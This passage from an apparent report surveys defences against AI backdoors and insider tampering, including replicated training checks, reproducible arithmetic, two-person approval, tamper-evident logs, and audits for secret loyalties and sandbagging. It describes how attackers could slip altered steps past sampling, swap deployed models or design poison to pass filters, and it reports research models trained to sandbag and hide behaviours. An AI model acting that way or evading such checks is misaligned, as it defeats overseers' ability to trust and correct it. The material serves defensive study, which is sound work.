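|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 8% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor using 250 scattered documents, which affected at most 250 training steps. A provider who added poison in the same way would have roughly an 8% chance of going undetected by a check that repeats 1% of the steps.

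A provider can do things that a data vendor cannot, such as putting many poisoned documents into one step. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples in total to learn a backdoor when each step contained more of them. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps to learn a backdoor, but they did not establish how many.

A provider could also edit the weights directly, which might take only one step. Jia and colleagues treat this as the worst case, in which the chance of catching the attacker is no better than the share of steps the client repeats. But a large, sudden edit may show up in the model's errors, which jumped when Ersoy and colleagues' attacker inserted a whole backdoor at once. The client should therefore repeat any step where the errors or weights change unusually, and choose the other steps to repeat at random.

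The formula also assumes that the client chooses each step separately. If the client repeats whole sub-runs instead, an attacker can put all 250 altered steps into one of them. A client that repeats one sub-run out of 45 then has a 2.2% chance of catching the attack. Repeating the same number of steps scattered through the run would raise the chance above 99%, but the provider would have to save the full weights before each of those steps. The provider would also have to commit to its results, for example by signing a record of them, before learning which steps the client had chosen.

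### Why honest runs differ

Two honest providers rarely produce exactly the same weights because computers round the result of almost every addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

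Training chips split very long sums among thousands of small processors. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that different chips divide this work differently and that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions. Results can also differ because chips from different makers generate different random numbers from the same starting point, and some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero.

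These differences start tiny but grow over many steps. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that two runs with identical settings can produce meaningfully different models. Lower-precision number formats make this worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a model across four chips instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predictions in a 4-bit format as in the usual 16-bit one.

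A checker who expects honest results to differ has to accept anything that is close enough, and an attacker can hide changes within that tolerance. An early scheme called proof of learning had this weakness. The trainer saved copies of the weights (checkpoints) throughout the run, and a checker repeated parts of the run and accepted them if the results were close to the saved copies. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes ways to forge such records with little computation. It concludes that nobody can make the scheme provably secure without a better theory of how training works.

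Even accidental mistakes can be hard to find by comparing overall measures of training runs, such as the model's error. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues found these measures too noisy to show where a calculation had gone wrong, so *OpGuard*, their method for debugging large training runs at ByteDance, compares the runs bit by bit.

### Making the results match exactly

If honest providers always got identical weights, the checker would need no tolerance, and any difference would mean someone had cheated or a machine had failed. Developers can already come close to this on a single type of chip by fixing the order of the additions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training a leading model this way with "minimal performance overhead", mainly to make debugging easier. But fixing the order in one major part of the calculation can reduce speed by up to 38%, according to *DASH* (2026), which offers a faster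 method.

Getting identical results from different types of chip is harder. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate with extra digits and then round the results, which removes most of the differences. Two chips sometimes still get answers on either side of a rounding boundary, so the trainer also records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those decisions. This gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip.

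Gensyn wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens (*OPEN-1B*, 2026). They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fingerprint of every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and see whether the fingerprint matches. Many volunteers could together check the whole run, which no single volunteer could repeat, by each replaying a few steps. On the 48 chips used for the run, training was 5.2 times slower than with ordinary software, or 6.7 times slower with fingerprinting.

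Rhyner and colleagues found an approach for 4-bit numbers that takes less computation. These numbers have so few digits that a chip can often add them without rounding, and then the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Their software checks that no rounding occurred and recalculates the sum exactly where it can't confirm this. In a 200-step test, a model with 8 billion weights came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

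In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples, so a second provider has to reproduce those too. In the Composer 2 pipeline, for example, it would have to repeat both the attempts Fireworks generated and the changes Cursor made to the weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab has helped make this kind of training fully reproducible.

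### Settling a disagreement between two providers

When two providers return different weights, the client knows that at least one is wrong but not which. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a way for a referee with little computing power to find out. The providers send fingerprints of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the last one on which they agree. The providers then retrain from there with more frequent checkpoints, until the referee has found the first step where they differ. The same process narrows the dispute to one operation within that step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The referee does that operation itself to see who was wrong.

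With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the providers have to repeat less than 6% of the run. The client gets the correct result if even one provider is honest, whereas Jia and colleagues' method needs several honest providers. An attacker would therefore have to control every provider the client hired. Each of these providers has to do the whole job, so the client pays for it at least twice. If they all return the same wrong weights, there is no dispute and the client accepts the weights.

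### Proofs of training

Some methods try to verify a training run without repeating much of it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, have the trainer hand over its data, code and checkpoints. They found that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, and measured this as:

memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

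If the trainer used the data it claims to have used between two checkpoints, the model's memorisation of that data should be highest at the second checkpoint. The trainer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the examples from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one example would completely change the weights and the order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that fits the finished model.

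These tests exposed trainers who joined two different runs together, made up checkpoints or left out some of the data they claimed to have used. They do not detect extra data, because the checker does not know what to test for. A large addition usually causes an unusual change in the weights, so the checker can see which stretch of training to repeat. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet find a small amount of added data or a slight change to the weights, and that either could create a backdoor. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning.

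Cryptography offers much stronger guarantees. A trainer can produce a mathematical proof that it did a calculation correctly, and a checker can verify the proof quickly without seeing the private data. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. Published times for proving one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, range from 15 to 22 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

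*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving only a finished model's test score. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses a test, and the trainer proves what the model scored. The proof contains no information about how the trainer made the model, so a backdoored model would pass unless the test happened to include the trigger.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
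|---|---|---|
| Extra digits and recorded rounding | 117 million weights | More precise arithmetic and a log of rounding decisions |
| Fixed order of additions, with a referee | 1 billion weights | About 60% slower, and at least two providers do the whole job |
| Fixed order of additions, in Open-1B | 1.6 billion weights | 5 to 7 times slower |
| Exact sums of 4-bit numbers | 8 billion weights across two chip makers | 12–61% slower with larger inputs |
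| Memorisation tests | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any steps repeated |
| Cryptographic proof of each training step | VGG-11 | At least 10,000 times the computation |
| Cryptographic proof of a test score | 13 billion weights | About two minutes for the main calculations |

Both fixed-order methods use the same Gensyn software, but the later test shows a larger slowdown, probably because its baseline was a more heavily optimised program. The 4-bit result is the most promising for large models, though it covers only 200 steps, a tiny part of a real training run.

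### When the recipe is poisoned

Replication shows that a provider followed the agreed recipe, which is the data, code, settings and starting weights. If a vendor has put 250 poisoned documents in the data, every honest provider will reproduce the backdoor, and their results will match. The same is true of a backdoor in the base model or a hidden branch in the architecture.

In the earlier seven-party example, repeating all of the compute provider's work elsewhere would stop that provider from acting alone, but any of the other six parties still could. The total risk would fall only slightly, as it would if the provider had been perfectly vetted.

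Replication would help more if the base-model maker and fine-tuner also let others repeat their work. Neither could then add secret data or edit the weights unnoticed, and any poison would have to be in a recipe that other people could read. If someone later found a backdoor, investigators could search the exact data that produced it. But most developers keep their recipes secret, and each extra provider that receives the data and weights could leak or steal them.

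### Thompson's compiler

Programmers have faced a similar problem with compilers, the programs that turn readable source code into instructions for a machine. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that added a backdoor to the program that checks users' passwords. When someone used it to build a new compiler, it added the same hidden behaviour to that one. The source code of both programs could be clean, so reading it would not reveal the backdoor.

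Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, set out a way to detect this. Suppose a programmer has a suspect compiler and its source code:

1. The programmer compiles that source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The result contains different machine instructions from the suspect compiler but should do the same job.
2. The programmer uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
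3. The programmer compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and was built by compiling its own source code with itself, it should be identical to the version rebuilt using the second compiler, because the source code determines which instructions the compiler produces. A hidden trick would show up as a difference between them. The second compiler can have faults of its own, as long as it does not contain the same trick, so an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers.

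AI training has a similar loop, since developers use existing models to filter data and write examples for new ones, and a backdoored model could pass its backdoor on this way. A developer could try to copy Wheeler's method by preparing the data with an unrelated model. But that model would choose and write different examples, so the new model would have different weights even if neither older model had a backdoor. Two clean compilers can also produce different output from the same source code, but Wheeler's method removes that difference with a second compilation, and training has no equivalent step.

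The nearest equivalent to Wheeler's test is for different companies to write their own training software and run the same recipe on different chips. If they use exact arithmetic, so that every sum has only one correct answer, and agree on every other detail of the calculation, their weights should match. Tampering with one company's software or chips would then cause a mismatch. The auditors of Open-1B lack this protection because they all rely on Gensyn's software. Even a perfect match would provide less assurance than Wheeler's test, because nobody can read trillions of tokens of training data the way a programmer can read a compiler's source code.

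## Two-person approval and tamper-evident records

Repeating a training run at a second provider shows whether the first provider followed the recipe, but it does not help if one of the developer's own engineers can change the recipe or replace the finished model without approval. To guard against this, the developer can require a second person to approve every change to the training data, code, weights and standing instructions. It also needs a record of each change that neither person can erase, because otherwise someone with enough access could skip the approval and delete the evidence.

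### What developers have promised

In its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic called for AI developers to adopt two-party control. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's own version. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. In code repositories that contain weights or security systems, every change needs a digital signature, and some changes need extra reviews.

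These rules mainly guard against theft. Anthropic left "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, a group it defines to include anyone who has access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That group includes the engineers best placed to plant a backdoor.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further, recommending that, once AI can automate AI research, every leading developer should be able to restrain malicious insiders with the highest level of access, even a chief executive, and guard against unauthorised changes to models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations alone, but it plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for this.

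Outside guidance is less complete. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a non-profit security group, recommends storing fingerprints of training data, checking them regularly, and keeping data preparation separate from training. The research organisation RAND has written a detailed framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for protecting models from tampering and want NIST to write one.

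### Following a model from data to release

A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. Changing a single character makes the check fail. If a vendor signs its recipes, the developer can tell whether anyone altered them on the way to the training run. But the signature does not show that the recipes are harmless, since a dishonest vendor could sign 250 poisoned ones.

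In a tamper-evident log, each new entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. Suppose entry 40 records that an engineer added lighthouse recipes to the cooking assistant's data. If the engineer later rewrites entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. To hide the change, the engineer would have to rewrite entry 41 and everything after it, and even that would fail if someone outside the team held a copy of the latest fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage where each record can be written only once.

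The table shows how approvals and records could fit together, based largely on their recommendations.

| Step | What two people approve | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Adding it to the training set | Its source, date and fingerprint, and which model wrote any AI-generated examples |
| Filtering data | Any change to the filters | Every filter applied and every alteration made |
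| Training | The code, settings and starting weights | A signed fingerprint of each checkpoint, and the data used since the last one |
| Testing | The choice of model to test | The results, with fingerprints of the weights, instructions and filters tested |
| Release | Putting that exact combination into service | Who approved it, which tests it passed and how it should behave |

A model can pass on hidden traits through harmless-looking text, particularly to another model built on the same base, so it matters which model wrote the AI-generated examples. If investigators later find a backdoor in one model, they can use the log to identify the datasets that model helped write.

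The approval system needs the same protection as the model. If one administrator can issue signing keys, switch off the approval requirement and replace every copy of the log, that person can still act alone.

### Swapping the finished model

An attacker can bypass every safeguard on training by changing the model after training ends. In a model swap, an insider copies the finished model, fine-tunes a backdoor into the copy elsewhere, and puts it on the servers in place of the original. Customers then use the altered model, even if the data was clean, the second provider's weights matched, and the evaluator tested a model with no backdoor. An insider could also swap the standing instructions, which are only a short piece of text.

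The weights stop changing once training ends, so the developer can check whether the weights on each server have the same fingerprint as the tested model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this periodically, ideally through hardware that the server's software cannot override. Without such hardware, an attacker who controls the server could make it return the right fingerprint while it runs the wrong model.

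Another approach is to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training to sabotage it or make it serve their own aims. By October 2026, the company had built a prototype that performs this check on its live service. While building it, Anthropic also began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

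The announcement gives no detection rate, and an attacker may need the altered model only briefly. As with random checks on training steps, sampling can miss rare tampering. If a developer re-ran a random 1% of conversations on a trusted copy of the model, an attacker who sent only ten conversations to the altered model would have about a 90% chance of going undetected.

### Plans A, B and C

Tom Davidson of the think tank Forethought described three levels of protection against secret loyalties in its *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). Under Plan C, the weakest, a company audits its trained model for hidden behaviour. Plan B also stops anyone from replacing a widely used model or its prompt, which Plan C does not reliably prevent. Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all the training data, which the company can filter before training and search afterwards.

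In a January 2026 research note that he called rough, Davidson guessed that the leading developers were at Plan C. He thought the easiest attack at that level would probably be to swap in an unaudited model, and better machine-learning research could not prevent that. He suggested spending only about 5% of research effort on Plan C, compared with 55% on Plan B and 40% on Plan A.

Under Plan B, an attacker has to get the backdoor into the model before the audit, but an auditor who does not know the trigger may miss it. Davidson expects Plan B to become inadequate eventually. Under Plan A, the attacker also has to put any poison in data that the company has recorded. The attacker might still test poisoned data against the company's filters until it passes, or use a half-trained copy of the model to design data that looks harmless. Davidson therefore suggests keeping the filters' details secret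 and vetting the origin of any data generated midway through training.

Anthropic's prototype is a step towards Plan B. Its central records could support Plan A if they cover all the training data and nobody can alter them. But Anthropic has stopped routinely checking a sample of post-training data for conflicts with the principles it sets for Claude. The check had found nothing that other reviews missed. It looked for conflicts that Claude could detect, so its clean results are weak evidence against poison designed to look harmless.

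### An intern at ByteDance

In 2024 an intern interfered with a colleague's training runs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan. An internal memo accused him of tampering with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources.

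The intern, Tian Keyu, admits stopping another intern's programs but disputes much of the rest. He says he did it about five times over ten days, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Former colleagues say he disrupted several projects from March until they caught him on 30 July, and disguised the interference as hardware trouble.

The colleagues' account gives only one side. Reporters for 凤凰网 looked up three people who had signed it and found that two were joint first authors of one of the affected projects (*被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). This suggests that the two were in a position to know what happened, but it does not prove their account. A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). An appeal was still pending in October 2026.

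ByteDance said on Toutiao, its own news platform, that the incident did not affect its commercial projects or large language models, according to the South China Morning Post. It also called rumours of losses in the millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated" (Mo and Goh, 2024). The dispute is about disrupted training, not a backdoor. But someone who can change a colleague's training code to make it fail may also be able to change what the model learns. Failed runs at least attract attention, yet the colleagues, if their dates are right, took more than four months to catch the person responsible.

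ByteDance reported the intern to his university and to industry bodies, but does not appear to have announced new rules on who can change training code. In another case, an algorithm engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes the case as Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model. Prison sentences like this may deter insiders if the company's records can show who made a change.

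### An unauthorised change to Grok

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok then started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said an unauthorised change had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one "circumvented" it.

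xAI did not disclose who was responsible, how they got round the review or whether anyone helped them. Grok blamed a rogue employee when users asked, but a chatbot's answer is not evidence of what happened inside the company. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

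After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees changing the instructions without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the instructions on GitHub. Outsiders can look for suspicious wording, but they cannot confirm that the published version is the one in use.

A second reviewer can also approve a bad change. The Decoder (2025) later reported that xAI had reversed some changes to Grok's instructions after Grok gave racist answers. If the reversed changes had gone through the new checks, a reviewer had approved them.

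Users noticed the May change within a day because its effects were obvious. A backdoor's trigger could be a phrase that a reviewer would have little reason to question.

### How often reviewers catch deliberate harm

There is little public evidence on how often a second person catches an insider. Nuclear sites have used two-person rules for decades, but there seem to be no published figures on how many attacks the rules have stopped. The closest figure for AI comes from Langford and colleagues' experiment with backdoors in a model's architecture, in which 37% of professional reviewers noticed a hidden branch.

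To see why the detection rate matters, suppose 50 engineers can each change a model and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being corrupt. These numbers are invented. The table shows the chance of a successful attack, assuming that a lone attacker must get past one honest reviewer and that two corrupt engineers always succeed.

| Approval rule | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| No second approval | 4.9% |
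| Reviewer catches 37% of malicious changes | 3.1% |
| Reviewer catches 95% | 0.4% |
| Reviewer catches all of them | 0.1% |

If reviewers catch 37% of malicious changes, most of the risk still comes from people acting alone. An attacker can also try again if colleagues mistake a rejected change for an honest error, and three independent attempts would give a 95% chance of getting at least one past the reviewers. The log should include rejected changes so that someone can notice a pattern.

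Assigning reviewers at random also helps. If one of the 50 possible reviewers is an accomplice, an attacker who can choose the reviewer gets the accomplice every time, while random assignment reduces that chance to 2%. Even imperfect review may deter some people, since a 37% chance of losing a job or going to prison is a serious risk.

### The cost of approvals and full records

Careful review takes a lot of time. Suppose 200 engineers each make three changes a day that need approval. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 100 hours a day, or full-time work for about 12 people. One-minute reviews would take 10 hours, but reviewers could do little more than check that the description sounds reasonable. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests may also stop looking closely. A developer could reserve thorough reviews for changes that affect the model's behaviour, but an attacker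 would try to make a malicious change look routine.

Urgent repairs create pressure for exceptions, and each exception may let someone act alone. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many security measures slow researchers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Anthropic has been running workloads in prototype high-security environments to measure the lost productivity, but has not given figures.

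Storage is another obstacle. The fullest record that Banerjee and Aarne describe would include the weights before and after every training step. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Kimi K2.5 takes up about 2.08 terabytes, so saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take about 208,000 terabytes, not counting the other information needed to resume training.

A more selective record would be much smaller. Ten trillion tokens of training data, at four bytes each, take up 40 terabytes. A 32-byte fingerprint for each of the 100,000 steps adds about 3 megabytes. Saving a full copy of the weights every thousand steps brings the total to about 250 terabytes. If the training is exactly repeatable, investigators can reconstruct the steps between those copies.

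### When the reviewer cannot judge the change

The US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires each person to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. AI developers often cannot meet that standard, so a second signature on a file of weights or training data may show only that the signer was expecting the file. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, and no reviewer can read a million training examples in a normal review. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, even an AI reviewer that knew how the attack worked failed to identify the poisoned data.

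The reviewer can still check where the file came from. Before approving new weights, for example, a reviewer could confirm that the file's fingerprint matches that of the weights produced by a logged training run that used approved code and data. This would expose a swapped file, but not poison already in the approved data.

Secrecy can make it harder for reviewers to judge a change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing work on data filters between teams, so that no insider can learn how to evade all of them. They acknowledge that this could produce worse filters and give more power to the few people who know the whole system. A reviewer from another team might also fail to recognise sabotage. One check that needs less expertise is to slip known bad examples into the data regularly and see whether the filters still catch them.

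If copies of one AI model write a change, review it and monitor the log, a single backdoor in that model could compromise all three steps. Anthropic says that people increasingly rely on today's models to write high-stakes code. It already uses Claude to help review routine changes, and plans to have AI search its development records for signs of tampering. A person may still sign the change, but the signature adds little protection if that person relies on the model's explanation. Forethought's note describes a similar danger, in which an insider uses a secret password to take over the models that might have reported the attack.

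A developer could require someone who understands the code to approve any change that affects training, and use another company's model to help review it. An attacker might then need a backdoor in both models, although the second model could miss the same flaws even without one. The log should also record which model wrote each change and which reviewed it. If one of them later turns out to have a backdoor, the developer can recheck every change it wrote or reviewed.

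## Independent evaluators

Approvals and logs can show who changed a model, but someone has to examine the model itself to find out whether it has a backdoor. If an evaluator caught every backdoor, and users received the model it had tested, none of the parties who work on the model in turn could plant one without the evaluator's help or silence.

An evaluator that misses some backdoors gives much less protection. In the earlier seven-party example, even an 80% catch rate left about seven times as much risk as a pipeline in which every attack needed two conspirators. The real catch rate depends on the kind of backdoor, who planted it and what the developer lets the evaluator see.

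### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test can find certain backdoors, if the mathematical problems behind modern cryptography are as hard as experts believe. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company could secretly sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last ones in the amount requested. The bank's accuracy tests would find nothing, because the model would handle ordinary applications correctly.

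One of the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues covers a tester who can only submit applications and read the decisions. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks each application for a hidden digital signature and overrides the normal decision if the signature is valid. Producing a valid signature takes a secret key, so a tester without it has practically no chance of finding an application that reveals the backdoor. The method works with any classifier, but they did not try to hide the component from someone who examines the weights.

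Another proof covers a tester who has the weights and the training data too, but it applies only to some very simple models with one layer of fixed random numbers and a final layer that training adjusts. The attacker trains the model honestly but uses random numbers that contain a secret pattern. Telling these apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider too hard. An attacker who knows the pattern can reverse any decision with a small change to the input.

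Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept because training a language model changes its weights repeatedly, and they leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Vafa's MIT lecture *Backdoors in ML* (2026) describes a newer proof that covers some deep networks, but that proof also requires a random first layer. Nobody appears to have proved that a language model trained in the ordinary way can contain a backdoor that is undetectable to someone with its weights.

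An attacker who can edit the weights directly has more options. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Someone inspecting those weights might notice something odd but not be able to work out a trigger.

A data vendor can't edit the weights, and Kaneko proved that this limits what it can hide. If a model can learn from labelled examples which inputs are triggers, an evaluator can train another model to recognise them with no more examples than the attacker used.

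Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the backdoor was meant to appear if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the evaluator's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. In another version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and neither set of models did better than guessing.

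However, the evaluator needs representative examples of the trigger and usually has none. The proof also doesn't cover a vendor that designs the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret key, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used this method to make a backdoor cryptographically hard to find.

A client can prevent some of these attacks without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers so that an attacker can't choose them. Alternatively, several servers could generate the numbers jointly, using a method that is safe as long as at least one server is honest. The client would also have to check that the provider followed the rest of the training procedure, for example by repeating steps elsewhere.

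A user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Vafa compares this to adding 595 and 1,431 on a calculator that gets a few sums wrong. The user picks a random number, adds it to 595, subtracts it from 1,431 and has the calculator add the two results. After many repetitions with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right, even if the calculator would have got the original sum wrong. This works for models whose task has a similarly simple structure, but there is no equivalent for a request such as one for a soup recipe.

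### A loyalty that questioning did not reveal

The theory deals with the worst case, but much simpler hidden behaviour can also get past an evaluator. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them when this would benefit a particular politician, and otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants.

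The training data included near misses, such as similar conversations about a different politician, in which the model refused. In new conversations that met the conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time in all three models. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not fit, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their answers. Among other methods, they asked the models directly about loyalties, wrote the start of an answer for them to finish, and had them write both sides of a conversation. The table shows how often these audits exposed the loyalty.

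| What the auditors knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances in which this loyalty appears | 0% |
| The politician, but not the circumstances | 0–17%, depending on the model and method |

They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model. It drew out the behaviour only when the auditors gave it both the politician and the circumstances, and then in 40–50% of conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time even before loyalty training, so auditors need comparisons. When Lamerton and Roger used their fixed prompts with full information, the 7-billion-weight model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for the right politician and 4–8% for four others.

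They also trained three models on mixtures of the poisoned conversations and increasing numbers of harmless ones. An AI monitor read 100 random examples from each mixture and scored how worrying they were.

| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appeared when it should | Best audit by auditors who knew the politician | Poisoned examples among those with the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
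| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

Reading the training data therefore worked much better than questioning the model. At the lowest share of poisoned data, 100 random examples would contain only about three poisoned ones, and the monitor gave one of them its top score. These numbers are tiny, though, and the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts. The filters in Draganov and colleagues' experiments missed almost all of the poisoned data designed to look harmless.

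The study also gives a first indication of how much data it takes to implant a loyalty. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty took the full set of about 60,000 conversations, including the near misses, to reach 70%. Diluting the poisoned data did little to stop the loyalty, but each model saw about the same number of poisoned examples, so the experiment does not show whether fewer would have been enough.

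*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders can make use of the fact that a loyalty has to favour somebody in particular. An evaluator could list the likely beneficiaries and test the model for loyalty to each one, but it would also have to guess the circumstances in which the loyalty would show. Testing 50 possible beneficiaries in 20 sets of circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations, not counting any comparisons with an untouched model. Finding suspicious training data could shorten the list considerably.

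### Blind auditing exercises

In a blind exercise, one team plants hidden behaviour and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest recent set of models for this. It contains 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

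With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. Its best tool raised this to 58% by having another AI model write varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text outside a conversation. Tools that used the model's internal numbers helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but lowered it slightly on those with the strongest training against confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest.

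The agent often failed even when it had the right evidence. When a model cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably use the evidence better. However, every model tested had a hidden behaviour, so the exercise does not show how often the agent would report one where there was none.

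The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise with human auditors. One of its teams trained five models. Some sandbagged (deliberately did badly on tests) unless the prompt contained a password, and the others were honest decoys. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. The team's online summary, *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, adds that the auditors got two right once they could fine-tune the models.

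Reading test transcripts and asking the models to confess were largely useless, because the sandbagging models closely imitated weaker ones. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, worked better. However, the other team had also trained the models to do odd but harmless things, such as overusing double negatives, and these set off false alarms. The auditors stopped trusting the probes, including one that had correctly identified a sandbagging model.

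In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, fine-tuning a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full ability every time. But fine-tuning also improved the honest models, so it did not show which models had been sandbagging. This method also requires an example of the correct behaviour, and an evaluator looking for an unknown backdoor does not know which behaviour to correct.

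### Searching inside the model

Evaluators do best against simple backdoors when they have the weights. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, recovered triggers without knowing the trigger, the hidden behaviour or the training data. Their method works as follows:

1. The evaluator gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and has it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often repeat examples they learned from, including poisoned ones.
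2. A program finds phrases that keep recurring in this text.
3. The evaluator adds each phrase to ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the phrase almost separately from the question, and its answers may become unusually predictable and very different from normal.
4. The evaluator tries the ten most suspicious phrases to see whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

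This method found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The evaluator does not need the exact trigger, because part of it often works.

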